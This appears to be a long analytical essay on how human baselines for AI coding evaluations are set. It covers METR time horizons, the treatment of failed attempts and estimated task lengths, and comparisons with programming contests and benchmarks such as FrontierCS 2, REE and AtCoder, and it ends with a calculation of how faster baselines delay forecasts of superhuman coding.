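Suppose three people try a task. One succeeds after two hours, another succeeds after four, and the third gives up after eight. METR leaves out the failure, so its average (a geometric mean) is 2.8 hours. Counting the failed attempt as eight hours would raise the average to four, and the true average must be higher still because the third person needed more than eight hours.

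Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when a study ends before every patient's outcome is known, can use a time known only to be more than eight hours. METR acknowledged in January 2026 that this method would increase its estimates of task length. It had left out failures because baseliners often failed for reasons unrelated to the length of the task. ErnestScribbler found that including failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, so a 12-hour horizon would become about 15 to 18 hours.

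That correction could be too large or too small, depending on why people failed. Basic survival analysis assumes that a person who stops after three hours would have needed about as long as those who were still working at that point. METR's pay gave people a reason to leave when they expected to need much longer, so the real increase could be larger than 47%. But a person who had never used the necessary tool might have failed after eight hours on a task that a suitable engineer could finish in two. If the claim is about suitable engineers, METR was right to leave such failures out.

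Testers therefore need to record the reason for each failure when it happens. The correction gives a better estimate of how long METR's own baseliners would need, but testers can't use it to estimate elite performance, because the failures of ordinary professionals are weak evidence of how quickly the best engineer would finish.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead uses the failures of METR's baseliners to measure human reliability. It looks for the task length at which an AI and the baseliners are equally likely to succeed. That length doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. The analysis suggests that AI would reach human level in roughly 2026 or 2027.

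Much of that difference could come from the shapes of the two curves. Both success rates fall as tasks get longer, but the human rate falls more gently. When two lines have similar slopes, a small rise in one moves their crossing point a long way. In METR's formula, if the human curve is 72% as steep as the AI's, the crossing point grows about 3.6 times as fast as the AI's own horizon, which matches the ratio of 6.8 months to 1.9 months. Early quitting also distorts the human curve. The 1.9-month figure is therefore weak evidence that AI is overtaking skilled engineers that quickly.

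### Stronger people on harder tasks

An error that affects all tasks equally wouldn't change the doubling time, but one that grows with task length would bias it. This could happen if METR found stronger people for its harder tasks to get them finished. ErnestScribbler says such a bias could change the doubling time and can't be tested with the available data.

Suppose an AI's horizon would grow from 1 hour to 16 hours in 16 months if the same people timed every task. That is four doublings, or one every 4 months. If the people who timed the longest tasks were instead twice as fast as the rest, the 16-hour tasks would count as 8-hour tasks. The chart would then show only three doublings, or one every 5.3 months, and AI progress would look slower than it was. If the people on the long tasks were weaker or less suited to them, progress would look faster than it was.

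METR argued in its January note that such an error would not affect the long-run doubling time much, because its tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length. The arithmetic supports this. A factor of 10,000 is about 13 doublings, and a 2.3-fold error between the shortest and longest tasks removes only 1.2 of them, making the doubling time about 10% too long. But the chart in the example above covers only four doublings, so a twofold error makes the doubling time a third too long. METR adds that most of its longer tasks have no human baselines, so a consistent error in their estimated lengths could distort the apparent acceleration in AI progress in 2025.

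Small distortions at the long end of the time scale matter because the existing data already fit very different forecasts. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four reasonable models to METR's data and found that they matched it about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Nguyen and Fithian found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. They assume that human time means the same thing on every task. A change in who supplied the times could produce a similar pattern, but so could a real difference between the tasks.

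Testing for the bias requires a record of who made each attempt. With an anonymous number for every baseliner, an analyst could fit a simple model:

log time = difficulty of the task − skill of the person + luck

The data would have to include every attempt, successful or not, and the time at which unsuccessful people stopped. Some people must also have attempted both short and long tasks. Otherwise, the model could not separate the difficulty of the tasks from the speed of the people who attempted them. If the people who attempted the long tasks were 1.5 times as fast as everyone else on the short ones, the analyst should multiply the long tasks' times by about 1.5 before drawing the trend. If nobody attempted both, METR could ask a few of the people from its longest tasks to do some of the short ones, which would take each person only a few hours.

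## Setting a human standard for tasks that take weeks

Correcting long-task times in this way requires people who have finished long tasks, and very few have. METR's original tasks mostly took contractors eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The larger set that METR (2026) released in January includes measured human times for only five of its longest tasks.

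This shortage already makes the strongest models' results imprecise. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was this wide, Cotra wrote, because the set has few very long tasks and the model had nearly exhausted it. Adding tasks narrows the interval. The January set cut the upper limit for the previous model, Opus 4.5, from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But the interval widened again with Opus 4.6, which came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

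### Why timing people stops working

Timing a hundred month-long attempts would cost millions of dollars, but the delay may be a bigger obstacle than the cost. To find an agent's limit, testers need some tasks that it usually completes and some that it usually fails. For an agent with a 40-hour horizon, the longest tasks should therefore take people 160 hours or more. An engineer who can spare 20 hours a week needs eight weeks for one such attempt. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, agents' horizons grow by more than 40% in those eight weeks. If writing the tasks, recruiting people and timing them takes six months, horizons more than triple before the human results are ready.

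Long attempts are also harder to supervise. Testers can watch someone work for a day, but over eight weeks an engineer will think about the problem on walks, mention it to colleagues and be tempted to ask an AI assistant for help. The recorded hours will miss some of that work, so even a completed attempt gives a less exact time than an eight-hour one.

Instead of timing experts on a task, testers can ask them to estimate how long it would take. This preserves the time horizon but replaces a measurement with a judgment. Testers can also compare the agent's work with code that experts have already written. That code is a real human achievement, but there is rarely a record of how long it took.

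### METR's November 2026 update

METR's latest update to its time-horizon chart, on November 20, added tasks that should take people far longer than the original ones, and more open-ended work (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The lengths of the new long tasks are estimates, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

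*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year. METR's original data, covering 2019 to 2025, showed a doubling about every seven months, or a little over threefold growth in a year.

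This was faster than people close to the work had expected. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. Models reached roughly 40 hours by November, although on a different set of tasks. A tester who had spent the year timing people on 24-hour tasks would have chosen tasks that were too short.

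That working week is METR's estimate of how long a suitable professional, not a top engineer, would need. The estimate depends on the person the estimator imagined, whereas with a measured time, readers can at least ask who the baseliners were.

The models did worse on work that needs judgment. In one test, they designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says the researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another test, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong, at Epoch AI, similarly found that no model met the organisation's standard for its employees.

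One explanation is that developers can train models on millions of coding and mathematics problems that a program checks automatically, but nobody can check the choice of a research direction so quickly. Testers face the same obstacle. A person could spend an hour or a month designing an evaluation, so the task has no natural length, and testers can't use a time horizon to measure how well a model does it. They can instead have both people and models design evaluations, then ask judges to score the designs without knowing who made each one.

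The definition of superhuman coding determines how much these results count against a claim of it. The *AI 2027* definition still lets people choose the experiments, so an agent could meet it and be poor at designing evaluations. But coding on a large project also takes judgment, such as about which of two designs will be easier to change in a year, and tests with automatic scores would miss a weakness in that judgment.

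### Checking estimates against measured times

The best direct check on experts' time estimates comes from outside coding. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes 480 tasks that Mercor built to test AI agents in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Experts with an average of 12.9 years' experience wrote the tasks and estimated how long a professional would need for each. Other experts then did 96 of the tasks from scratch, having neither written nor reviewed them.

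The experts' estimates for those 96 tasks averaged 1.70 hours and the measured times averaged 1.37 hours, so the experts overestimated by 0.33 hours, or 24%, on average. Vidgen and colleagues report a difference of 0.45 hours, or 33%. They appear to have subtracted 1.37 hours from 1.82 hours, the average estimate for all 480 tasks, although nobody timed the other 384.

An error of 24% is small compared with the differences between engineers, which is encouraging for anyone who relies on estimates. But large errors on single tasks can cancel out in an average. The tasks were also short. Someone estimating a month of programming has to allow for unforeseen bugs, misunderstandings and changes of plan, and it is easy to allow too little. Estimates for week-long coding tasks could therefore be too low, even though those for the short office tasks were too high.

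The direction of the error affects the trend as well as the horizon. The table is based on the assumptions that only METR's long tasks have inaccurate times and that an agent's horizon moves from the short tasks to the long ones within a year.

| Estimates for the long tasks | True length of a "40-hour" task | True doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 24% too high | 32 hours | 4.0 months |
| Accurate | 40 hours | 3.6 months |
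| Half the true length | 80 hours | 2.8 months |

Testers can reduce an error that all the estimates share by timing people on a random sample of the long tasks. If the sampled tasks take 1.5 times as long as estimated, the testers multiply every estimate by 1.5. The sample has to be large enough to make this correction precise. If a single estimate is typically wrong by a factor of two in either direction, five timed tasks, the number METR had in January, would give the correction to within about 36% (one standard deviation), and twenty would give it to within about 17%. Luck in the timed attempts would make both margins somewhat wider.

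Evaluators could also divide a long task into parts and time a different engineer on each. Twelve people could cover a 120-hour project in two days, but each would first have to learn the project. If that took each person about 80 minutes, as it did for newcomers to METR's repository, it would add about 16 hours to the total. The total would also leave out the work of planning the parts and fitting them together, which may be the hardest work in a large project.

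Having people attempt the work also exposes faulty tasks. The independent experts in the Vidgen study found minor problems with the instructions, grading criteria or recorded details in 10% of the tasks they tried. A tester who only collects estimates won't find these faults, and an agent may then fail a task that no engineer could have passed.

A claim about elite engineers depends as much on what the estimators are asked as on how accurate they are. Vidgen and colleagues asked about an industry professional, but a tester could ask about a more specific kind of person, such as an engineer with five years at a leading AI company who already knows the codebase. The tester should first check the estimators' accuracy on tasks that such engineers have completed, because otherwise an estimate for the best engineer in a company is little more than a guess.

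Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing diagnostic plots alongside time horizons, especially when a benchmark adds longer tasks. One useful plot would show agents' success rates against estimated task length. If agents succeed as often on tasks labelled 80 hours as on those labelled 20, either the labels are poor or human time is a poor predictor of how difficult tasks are for agents. The plot can't show which, but either way it would give readers a reason not to trust a horizon in that range.

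### Rebuilding a program

The second substitute starts from software that people have already finished. In MirrorCode, a June 2026 test from Epoch AI, agents rebuild whole programs. One agent rebuilt a toolkit of 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251. An engineer paid $200 an hour would earn that in 75 minutes, so the agent would be much cheaper even if the engineer needed only a day.

The human time for such a program, several weeks, is also an estimate, and any claim about speed depends heavily on it. If an engineer would need three 40-hour weeks, the agent was 8.6 times as fast, and if the best engineer would need only one, it was 2.9 times as fast. The superhuman coder definition requires an average of 30 times the best engineer's speed, which this run would reach only if the best engineer needed 420 hours, or ten and a half weeks.

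Rebuilding a program is also easier to specify than most large projects. The original program defines everything the new one should do, whereas the engineers who wrote it had to decide what would be useful. The result is strong evidence that agents can keep a large coding project on track for many hours, but weaker evidence about how they would handle requirements that are vague or change along the way.

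### Beating researchers' published code

In *FrontierCS 2*, Mang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use existing code to set a human standard based on quality instead of time. They took code that researchers had released with their papers, deleted the part that implemented each paper's main contribution, and asked agents to write something better than the deleted code. The 48 tasks cover 13 areas of computer science, including databases, security and robotics. They come from slightly fewer than 48 papers, because a few tasks share a source and one is an original code-breaking challenge.

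Each agent had five hours and no internet access. It could submit a change at any time and receive a score on practice cases, but it never saw the scoring program or the authors' code. Mang and colleagues had the agent choose its own final submission, because choosing is part of a researcher's job, and then scored that submission on cases that included new ones.

To pass, a submission had to meet a threshold on every measure in every case. For example, in a task on faster video generation, the agent's code had to run in at most 96% of the time the authors' code took, and three measures of picture quality had to stay within narrow limits around the authors' results. A submission can therefore beat the human standard by being clearly faster, even if its quality is very slightly worse.

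The best of the 12 agents, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 28 of the 48 tasks, or 58%. With one run per task, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 44% to 72%. On 16 of the tasks, every agent failed. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports a later leaderboard of 20 models, on which two versions of Gemini 4 passed 26 tasks each and GPT-6 Astra passed 22. Running Opus 5.5 on all 48 tasks cost about $1,400, including computing, or $29 per task.

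The strict passing rule excluded most runs that beat the authors' code on the overall score, because they failed on at least one measure or case. No run passed the video task. GPT-6 Astra came closest. Its videos took less time than the authors' on every clip and were on average closer to the result of the full calculation, but it failed because the picture quality was too low in two clips. A company that needs dependable code might agree with that verdict, while a researcher looking for a better method might count the run as a success.

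An expert would notice things that neither the pass mark nor the score captures. One task concerns private information retrieval, which lets someone look up a database entry without the server learning which entry it was. In the paper's version, every reply carries one extra value for each group of entries in the database. The model Muse Wonder 1.0 replaced all these values with two checksums, making each lookup 27% smaller. GPT-6.1 Sol scored slightly higher with a far smaller saving. Mang and colleagues found the better idea only by reading the submitted code, which is a good reason for certifiers to have engineers read code as well as scores.

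### Improving scientific programs

Xuan's *REE* test favors the agents more, because they begin with a working program and need only a higher final score than the expert solution to win. Opus 5.5 won on 86 of the 100 scientific problems. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026), evidently a report on the same test, adds that Opus 5.5 won by more than five points on 72 of the problems. Two models from other companies, GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.7, won on 67 and 61. Hidden cases determined the final scores, so an agent could not win just by fitting its program to the data it had seen.

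Each model ran only once per problem, so the gap between Opus 5.5's 86 wins and GPT-6.1 Sol's 81 could easily be luck. Luck is a much less likely explanation for a lead of more than five points on 72 problems.

| | MirrorCode | FrontierCS 2 | REE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's job | Rebuild a whole program | Replace the deleted part of a research project | Improve a working program |
| Time | 14 hours in one run | 5 hours | Up to 12 hours |
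| Human standard | Estimated working time | Authors' code, on every measure and case | Expert solution's score |
| Best result | A 16,000-line toolkit | 28 of 48 tasks | 86 of 100 problems |

The difference between 58% and 86% doesn't mean that the researchers in FrontierCS 2 were better than the experts in REE. The agents in REE had more time, an easier start and only one score to beat. If REE had required a win on every separate measure, as FrontierCS 2 did, its 86% would probably have been lower.

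### Weaknesses of existing code as a standard

The people who wrote the code may have wanted something other than the highest score. In another FrontierCS 2 task, agents redesigned a circuit that decides which packet of data a network switch sends next. Opus 5.5 produced the fastest design, but it was also one of the largest, and it can't handle as many priority levels as the original was built for. The test rewarded speed and ignored size. The original circuit's designers had aimed at a goal that the test left out, so their lower score doesn't show that they are worse engineers.

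A paper needs a method that is clearly better than earlier ones. Once researchers have shown that, they may also stop improving their code, because another 5% of speed may not be worth a week's work. Agents in these tests keep trying to raise their score until time runs out. Whether the humans made a full effort is as much a concern here as with paid baseliners, who, unlike the researchers, were asked to make one.

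The number of hours the researchers worked on the deleted code is also unknown. A research project may last a year, but much of that time goes to finding a problem worth solving, running comparisons and writing the paper. The code might have taken 200 hours or 20, so an agent that beats it in five hours could be 40 times as fast or 4 times as fast. The agent also has an advantage because the gap in the code shows where an improvement is possible, which the researchers had to discover themselves.

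The agent may also have seen the work during training, since the papers behind both the database lookup and the network circuit date from 2024. Cutting off the internet doesn't prevent this. How much it matters depends on the test. An agent that remembered a program's source code could do very well at rebuilding it. In FrontierCS 2, reproducing a paper's code from memory would at best produce a tie, which fails on tasks that require the agent to be at least 4% faster. Remembering the method could still save the agent hours by giving it something to improve.

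Testers can check whether an agent is relying on memory by comparing its results on tasks from before and after the end of its model's training data. Suppose it passes 70% of 24 older tasks and 40% of 24 newer ones. That gap is just large enough that luck is an unlikely explanation. Memory would be a plausible cause, although the newer tasks might be harder.

Despite these weaknesses, existing code allows a comparison with specialists' actual work, which estimates don't. When an agent passes a FrontierCS 2 task, its code does better on the chosen measures than code that specialists were willing to publish. An agent that does this on more than half of a varied set of tasks is clearly working at a high level. Showing that it codes better than those specialists would take more evidence, because they never attempted the same assignment.

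Some of that missing evidence would be fairly cheap to collect. Testers could give strong engineers the same incomplete projects, practice scores and five-hour limit as the agent. One attempt at each of the 48 tasks would cost $48,000 at $200 an hour. If the engineers passed 10% of the tasks, an agent that passed 58% would have a large lead at five hours. The testers could then choose ten of the failed tasks at random and pay the engineers to keep working on them for up to two more weeks, recording when each one passed. That would cost up to $160,000 more, and it would begin to show how long a person needs to match what the agent does in five hours.

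## What direct contests with the best programmers have shown

In programming contests, people and AI systems already face the same problems under the same time limit. Organisers choose the strongest entrants by past results, and the problems are new to everyone. In July 2025, a person still beat OpenAI's system in one of the hardest contests. By August 2026, AI systems had outscored the best people in contests for individual experts, university teams and school students.

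| Contest | People | Time | Best human result | AI result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtCoder heuristic final, 2025 | 12 finalists | 10 hours | 1.81 trillion points | 1.65 trillion (OpenAI) |
| ICPC World Finals, 2025 | University teams of three | 5 hours | 11 of 12 problems | 12 (OpenAI), 10 (Google) |
| AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058, December 2025 | 804 entrants | 4 hours | Second place | First place (Sakana AI) |
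| AtCoder heuristic final, 2026 | 12 finalists | Two days | Second place | First place (OpenAI) |
| AtCoder algorithm final, 2026 | 12 finalists | 7 hours | 4,300 points | 8,300 (OpenAI) |
| International Olympiad in Informatics, 2026 | 375 school students | 10 hours | 498.27 points | 535.4 (Nvidia) |

### AtCoder: from second place to two wins

AtCoder, a Japanese contest organiser, holds its World Tour Finals in Tokyo, with two divisions. In the algorithm division, contestants must find exact solutions that run fast enough. In the heuristic division, they all work on one problem that is too large to solve perfectly, and the program with the best score wins.

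The finalists are elite by a criterion anyone can check. For the 2026 finals, AtCoder added up each person's points from its 2025 contests, from 100 for first place and 75 for second down to 1 for thirtieth, and invited the top 12 in each division. Because the total covers a year of contests, luck on any one day matters much less than in a single qualification task.

OpenAI sponsored the 2025 finals and entered an AI system in the heuristic division. PC Gamer's *Humanity has prevailed (for now!)* (2025) reports that everyone had ten hours and identical hardware, and had to wait five minutes between submissions. According to GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025), the system led for most of the contest, but Przemysław Dębiak, a former OpenAI employee who competes as Psyho, overtook it and won by about 9.5%. The points come from a formula specific to that problem,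 so the margin doesn't mean that Dębiak was 9.5% better at programming. He had slept for only about ten hours in the previous three days, so a rested engineer might have won by more.

The next year's heuristic final lasted two days, and the organisers chose a problem they expected to suit people. OpenAI won easily. In Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), Dębiak said people would probably need at least a few more days to match the winning score, but stressed that this was hard to predict. If they needed three more days, or five in total, the system was at least 2.5 times as fast. The rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) barred submissions between 22:00 and 08:00 but don't mention working overnight, so an agent that kept going would have had ten more hours than a finalist who slept.

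The algorithm final the following day had a clearer result. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) lists five problems worth 8,300 points, and OpenAI's system earned them all. The runner-up earned 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). No finalist solved problem C or problem E, so the runner-up must have solved the other three. Combining the best human attempts on each problem would therefore also give 4,300. The system beat both the best individual and this tougher composite standard by 4,000 points, and the margin might have been larger with more problems to solve.

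Dębiak, who followed the algorithm final online, described problems of this kind as hard to think through but fairly easy to implement, so fast typing doesn't explain the win. The system failed several times at problem D before solving it after about three hours.

The amount of computing behind the win isn't public, so nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the system would have won under a cost-parity rule. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said on the contest's livestream that the system had no internet access. It combined a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small program that let it use more computing during the contest.

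The change was recent. Minaiev said that OpenAI couldn't have solved most of the problems six months earlier. In April, *GrandCode* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) still described competitive programming as one of the last human strongholds in coding. The best earlier result it cited was eighth place, which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think achieved outside live conditions.

A single win can exaggerate how good a system is. In December 2025 an agent from Sakana AI, a Japanese AI company, beat 804 people in one of AtCoder's regular four-hour heuristic contests, but its rating over all the contests it had entered was equivalent to 66th place among active users. Sakana AI put the cost at about $1,300, or $325 an hour, which is less than some senior engineers earn. The agent made 4,773 calls to two language models. Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, found a vast number of experiments in the agent's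 logs and a search method he had not foreseen, but no sign of the insight he had expected a good solution to need.

OpenAI's two wins in 2026 are stronger evidence than Sakana AI's because they came against finalists with a year of top results, but they cover only two contests and six problems.

### University teams and school students

In the 2025 World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), where each team of three students shares one computer, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems in five hours, and the best human team solved 11. In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Google and OpenAI's coding wins at university competition*, OpenAI said that its first submission was correct on 11 problems and its ninth on the hardest one. Without feedback from the judges, it would therefore have solved 11, the same as the best human team. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that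 Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10, which would have put it in second place.

These results compare an AI system with a team of students, though the students have to take turns at the keyboard. OpenAI said its system had the same time limit and judging as the students. A commenter on a post by jonathanirvings on the programming site Codeforces was suspicious of a statement that OpenAI's team "was not limited by the more restrictive Championship environment". No AI result from the 2026 World Finals has been found.

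The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is an individual contest for school students. In 2025 OpenAI's system finished behind only five of the 330 contestants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score* (2025). In August 2026 a system from the chipmaker Nvidia scored 535.4 out of 600. The highest-scoring contestant, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, according to Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026).

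Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, report that Nvidia ran the system during the contest, before the problems became public. The system had the same two five-hour sessions as the students, with three problems per session and no internet access. It could submit up to 50 solutions per problem, at most one a minute, and see each one's score. The olympiad didn't supervise the run or include it in the official ranking.

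The system worked on each problem in five rounds:

1. It generated 200 candidate programs, or 1,000 in the last round.
2. It picked ten without knowing their official scores. In the first four rounds it chose programs that differed from one another. In the last round it ran every candidate on 100 test inputs of its own and kept those that did best.
3. It submitted the ten and received a score for each part of the problem.
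4. It used those scores, and three of its earlier solutions, to write the next round's candidates.

That comes to as many as 1,800 candidates per problem and 10,800 for the whole contest. The system needed many candidates to score well. On the previous year's problems, a general version of the model averaged 304 points with one solution per problem, far short of the gold-medal threshold of 438.3, and 502 after five rounds.

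Making many attempts doesn't invalidate the result, because the system had to choose its own 50 submissions within the contest's time limit, and students also write several versions and learn from their scores. But the win reflects the whole system, including its computing power, and Ficek and colleagues say the comparison wasn't based on equal resources.

At its peak the system used 760 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Ten hours at that level would be 7,600 chip-hours, which would cost $19,000 at the $2.50 an hour that TasteVal paid for an older chip. That is nearly four times what an engineer on $500 an hour earns in ten hours. The true cost could be lower, because average use was probably below the peak, or higher, because newer chips probably cost more.

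The 37-point margin could also be due to luck. After the contest, Ficek and colleagues ran their standard version of the system five times on the same problems. It averaged 521.7 points, but the scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, and the lowest was just below Xu's. However, Xu's score was the highest of 375 in the contest (Zhong, 2026, *IOI 2026*), so good luck had probably raised it, and a typical run of the system still beat it. The olympiad's contestants are school students, and however gifted they are, beating them doesn't show that an AI is better than the best professional engineers.

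### Anthropic's hiring test

Anthropic's test for performance engineers, who make AI models run faster on its chips, is closer to the work of an AI company. Hume describes in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* how he designed the test and had to replace it as Claude improved. Candidates get a slow program for a simulated chip and try to make it run in fewer clock cycles. More than 1,000 people have taken the test since early 2024, and they were allowed to use AI.

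The first version had a four-hour limit. In 2025, Claude Opus 4 beat almost all the applicants, so Hume made the problem harder and cut the limit to two hours. Claude Opus 4.5, working alone, then matched the best two-hour human result, which came from someone who had used Claude 4 heavily.

| Attempt | Clock cycles (fewer is better) |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 in a casual session, about equal to the best human in two hours | 1,790 |
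| Opus 4.5, two hours in Anthropic's own test system | 1,579 |
| Opus 4.5, 11.5 hours in that system | 1,487 |
| Opus 4.5, many hours in an improved system | 1,363 |

When Hume first watched Opus 4.5 attempt the test, the model stopped early at an apparent hard limit, where most people also stop. It found the trick that gets round the limit after Hume told it how low the count could go, a hint that candidates would not normally get. The later result of 1,579 came from a more rigorous trial, though, and is about 12% better than the best human result in two hours.

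People who kept working did better than Claude. Hume wrote in January 2026 that the fastest human solution was still substantially ahead of anything Claude had achieved, but he doesn't give its cycle count or the hours it took. Extra time helped the agent little at first, with an increase from 2 hours to 11.5 cutting its cycle count by only 6%. This matches the older pattern on RE-Bench, where agents led under short time limits and people led under long ones. Opus 4.5 is well behind the models that lead TasteVal, so people may no longer be ahead.

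To find a replacement, Hume first tried a problem based on a difficult optimisation from his own work, and Opus 4.5 solved it when given longer to think. He then wrote puzzles that use a tiny, unusual instruction set, and Opus 4.5 did worse on these than his colleagues. He thinks this is because many engineers have written about the first kind of problem and few about the second. The new test is useful for hiring, but it would be biased as a comparison of people and AI because Hume kept the puzzles on which the AI did badly.

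### A reverse-engineering comparison

Reverse engineers work out what a program does from its compiled version, without the source code. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents two reverse-engineering challenges, RPC and Secrets, that 48 people had attempted in an earlier study. The score, from 0 to 7, is the number of key facts understood about the program. The human standard was the ten people who scored the most points per unit of time on each challenge.

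A common mistake is to conclude that two groups are equally good because a test finds no significant difference between them. A small study may simply have missed the difference. Doria and colleagues instead ran a non-inferiority test, which asks whether the data can rule out that the agents are more than one point worse. They calculated

*D* = average agent score − average human score

and looked for evidence that *D* is greater than −1. An agent passes if the lower end of the 95% range for *D* is above −1.

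| | RPC | Secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Ten best people | 6.70 | 5.50 |
| Three frontier agents, average | 5.20 | 5.07 |
| Difference (*D*) | −1.50 | −0.43 |
| Lower end of the range for *D* | −2.21 | −0.92 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |

The frontier agents as a group failed the test on RPC (*p* = 0.889) and passed it on Secrets (*p* = 0.029). These results don't show whether the agents scored significantly lower than the people. A rough calculation from the published standard deviations puts the gap at about four standard errors on RPC, which is very unlikely to be luck, and about 1.6 on Secrets, which could easily be luck.

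The group averages combine agents that performed very differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro was far behind the others, while GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 each passed both challenges. Those two averaged 6.7 on RPC, the same as the people, and 6.0 on Secrets, half a point above the people. Kimi K3, which anyone can download, also passed both. The study gives good support to the claim that the best agents matched these people, but any conclusion about "frontier AI" as a group depends on which agents are included.

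The human standard is lower than "the ten best" might suggest, because the ten were only the top fifth of a group of 48 that included novices. But the researchers chose them using the same attempts that supplied their scores, so luck probably raised the standard somewhat. Although the choice also favoured fast people, the three successful models were still 7.2 times as fast on RPC and 4.2 times as fast on Secrets, taking about 11 minutes on each.

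The study can't establish superhuman ability in understanding, however good the agents are, because the people averaged 6.7 out of 7 on RPC and an agent could beat that by only 0.3 points. A certifier needs tasks on which the best people fall well short of full marks, as the AtCoder finalists did.

### How far contest skill carries over to engineering

One reason to take the wins seriously is the strength of the human opponents. AtCoder's finalists had proved themselves over a year on the same kind of problem, unlike most panels of contractors. The 2026 winner could earn a million yen, plus another 600,000 for a person who finished ahead of the AI. Published solutions can't explain the result, since the problems were new and the system was offline. No other comparison so far has shown an AI beating such clearly identified experts by such a wide margin.

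The skill is also useful outside contests. Sakana AI says that heuristic contests draw on industrial problems such as planning deliveries and scheduling factories, and Anthropic's engineers do the kind of optimisation in Hume's test as part of their jobs. The winning AtCoder model was comparable to one that OpenAI was about to sell, so it wasn't a specialised system like a chess computer. An agent also solved two problems that none of the 12 finalists solved, which is evidence against the view that agents lack the raw problem-solving ability of top engineers.

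The best evidence on the other side comes from Anthropic. Among people, a high score on Hume's test predicted good work. One early applicant far outscored everyone else, joined the company and soon found a way around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch. But Anthropic kept hiring performance engineers after Opus 4.5 matched its best candidates on the test, which it would have had little need to do if the score predicted the same thing for AI. Hume says these engineers still do difficult debugging, design systems, check that systems are correct and simplify Claude's code. He says this work is hard to test objectively without a lot of time or shared context.

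The same contest score can predict different things for people and AI because human abilities tend to come together. Someone who can solve a very hard algorithm problem has usually also learned to read other people's code, ask what a customer meant and notice when a result looks wrong. An agent may have the first ability without the others. Contests don't test the others, because each problem comes with a precise statement and an automatic judge, contestants write the program from scratch, and nobody has to maintain it afterward. Contests also reward an agent for producing thousands of candidate programs and discarding nearly all of them, which works only when candidates are easy to score.

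The wins therefore justify calling AI superhuman at short, precisely stated programming problems, at least when it can use a lot of computing power. They also make it more likely that agents can beat top engineers at other work, especially work that a program can score, where the FrontierCS 2 and REE results also support this conclusion. The wins are weak evidence that agents can beat top engineers at debugging or redesigning a large system.

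The speeds measured in these contests are also far below the requirement for a superhuman coder. The largest speed ratio is 7.2, against the required 30, and comes from a task that took good reverse engineers 75 minutes. The algorithm final has no speed ratio because the finalists never solved two of the problems. If AtCoder let them keep working on those two after the contest, the time they needed would show how far ahead the system was.

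## How the choice of baseline moves the date of the claim

A contest organiser can show exactly whom an AI has beaten, but forecasts of superhuman coding mostly rely on METR's time horizons, which are based on how long ordinary professionals take to complete tasks in unfamiliar projects. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these times probably overestimate how long an expert needs, because these professionals know much less about each task than people who do such work in their jobs. Using elite engineers' times instead would therefore shorten the horizons and push back the date of any claim that depends on them.

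### The basic calculation

Suppose an AI has a horizon of *H* hours when METR's baseliners supply the times, and the horizon doubles every *D* months. It reaches a threshold of *T* hours after this many months:

*D* × log₂(*T* / *H*)

Now suppose elite engineers, who are *r* times as fast, supply the times. Every task becomes *r* times shorter, so the AI's horizon falls to *H* / *r*, and it reaches the same threshold after this many months:

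*D* × log₂(*rT* / *H*)

Subtracting one from the other gives the delay:

delay = *D* × log₂(*r*)

The delay doesn't depend on *H* or *T*, so it is the same whether the threshold is a day or a year. log₂(*r*) is the number of extra doublings the AI needs to make up for the faster engineers. It needs one if they are twice as fast and two if they are four times as fast.

The table uses the 3.6-month doubling time from the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, with METR's older seven-month figure for comparison. Each date is when a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 would reach 160 hours, a working month.

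| Speed ratio (*r*) | Delay, doubling every 3.6 months | Date of a 160-hour horizon | Delay, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (METR's baseliners) | None | June 2027 | None |
| 2 | 3.6 months | October 2027 | 7.0 months |
| 2.3 | 4.3 months | November 2027 | 8.4 months |
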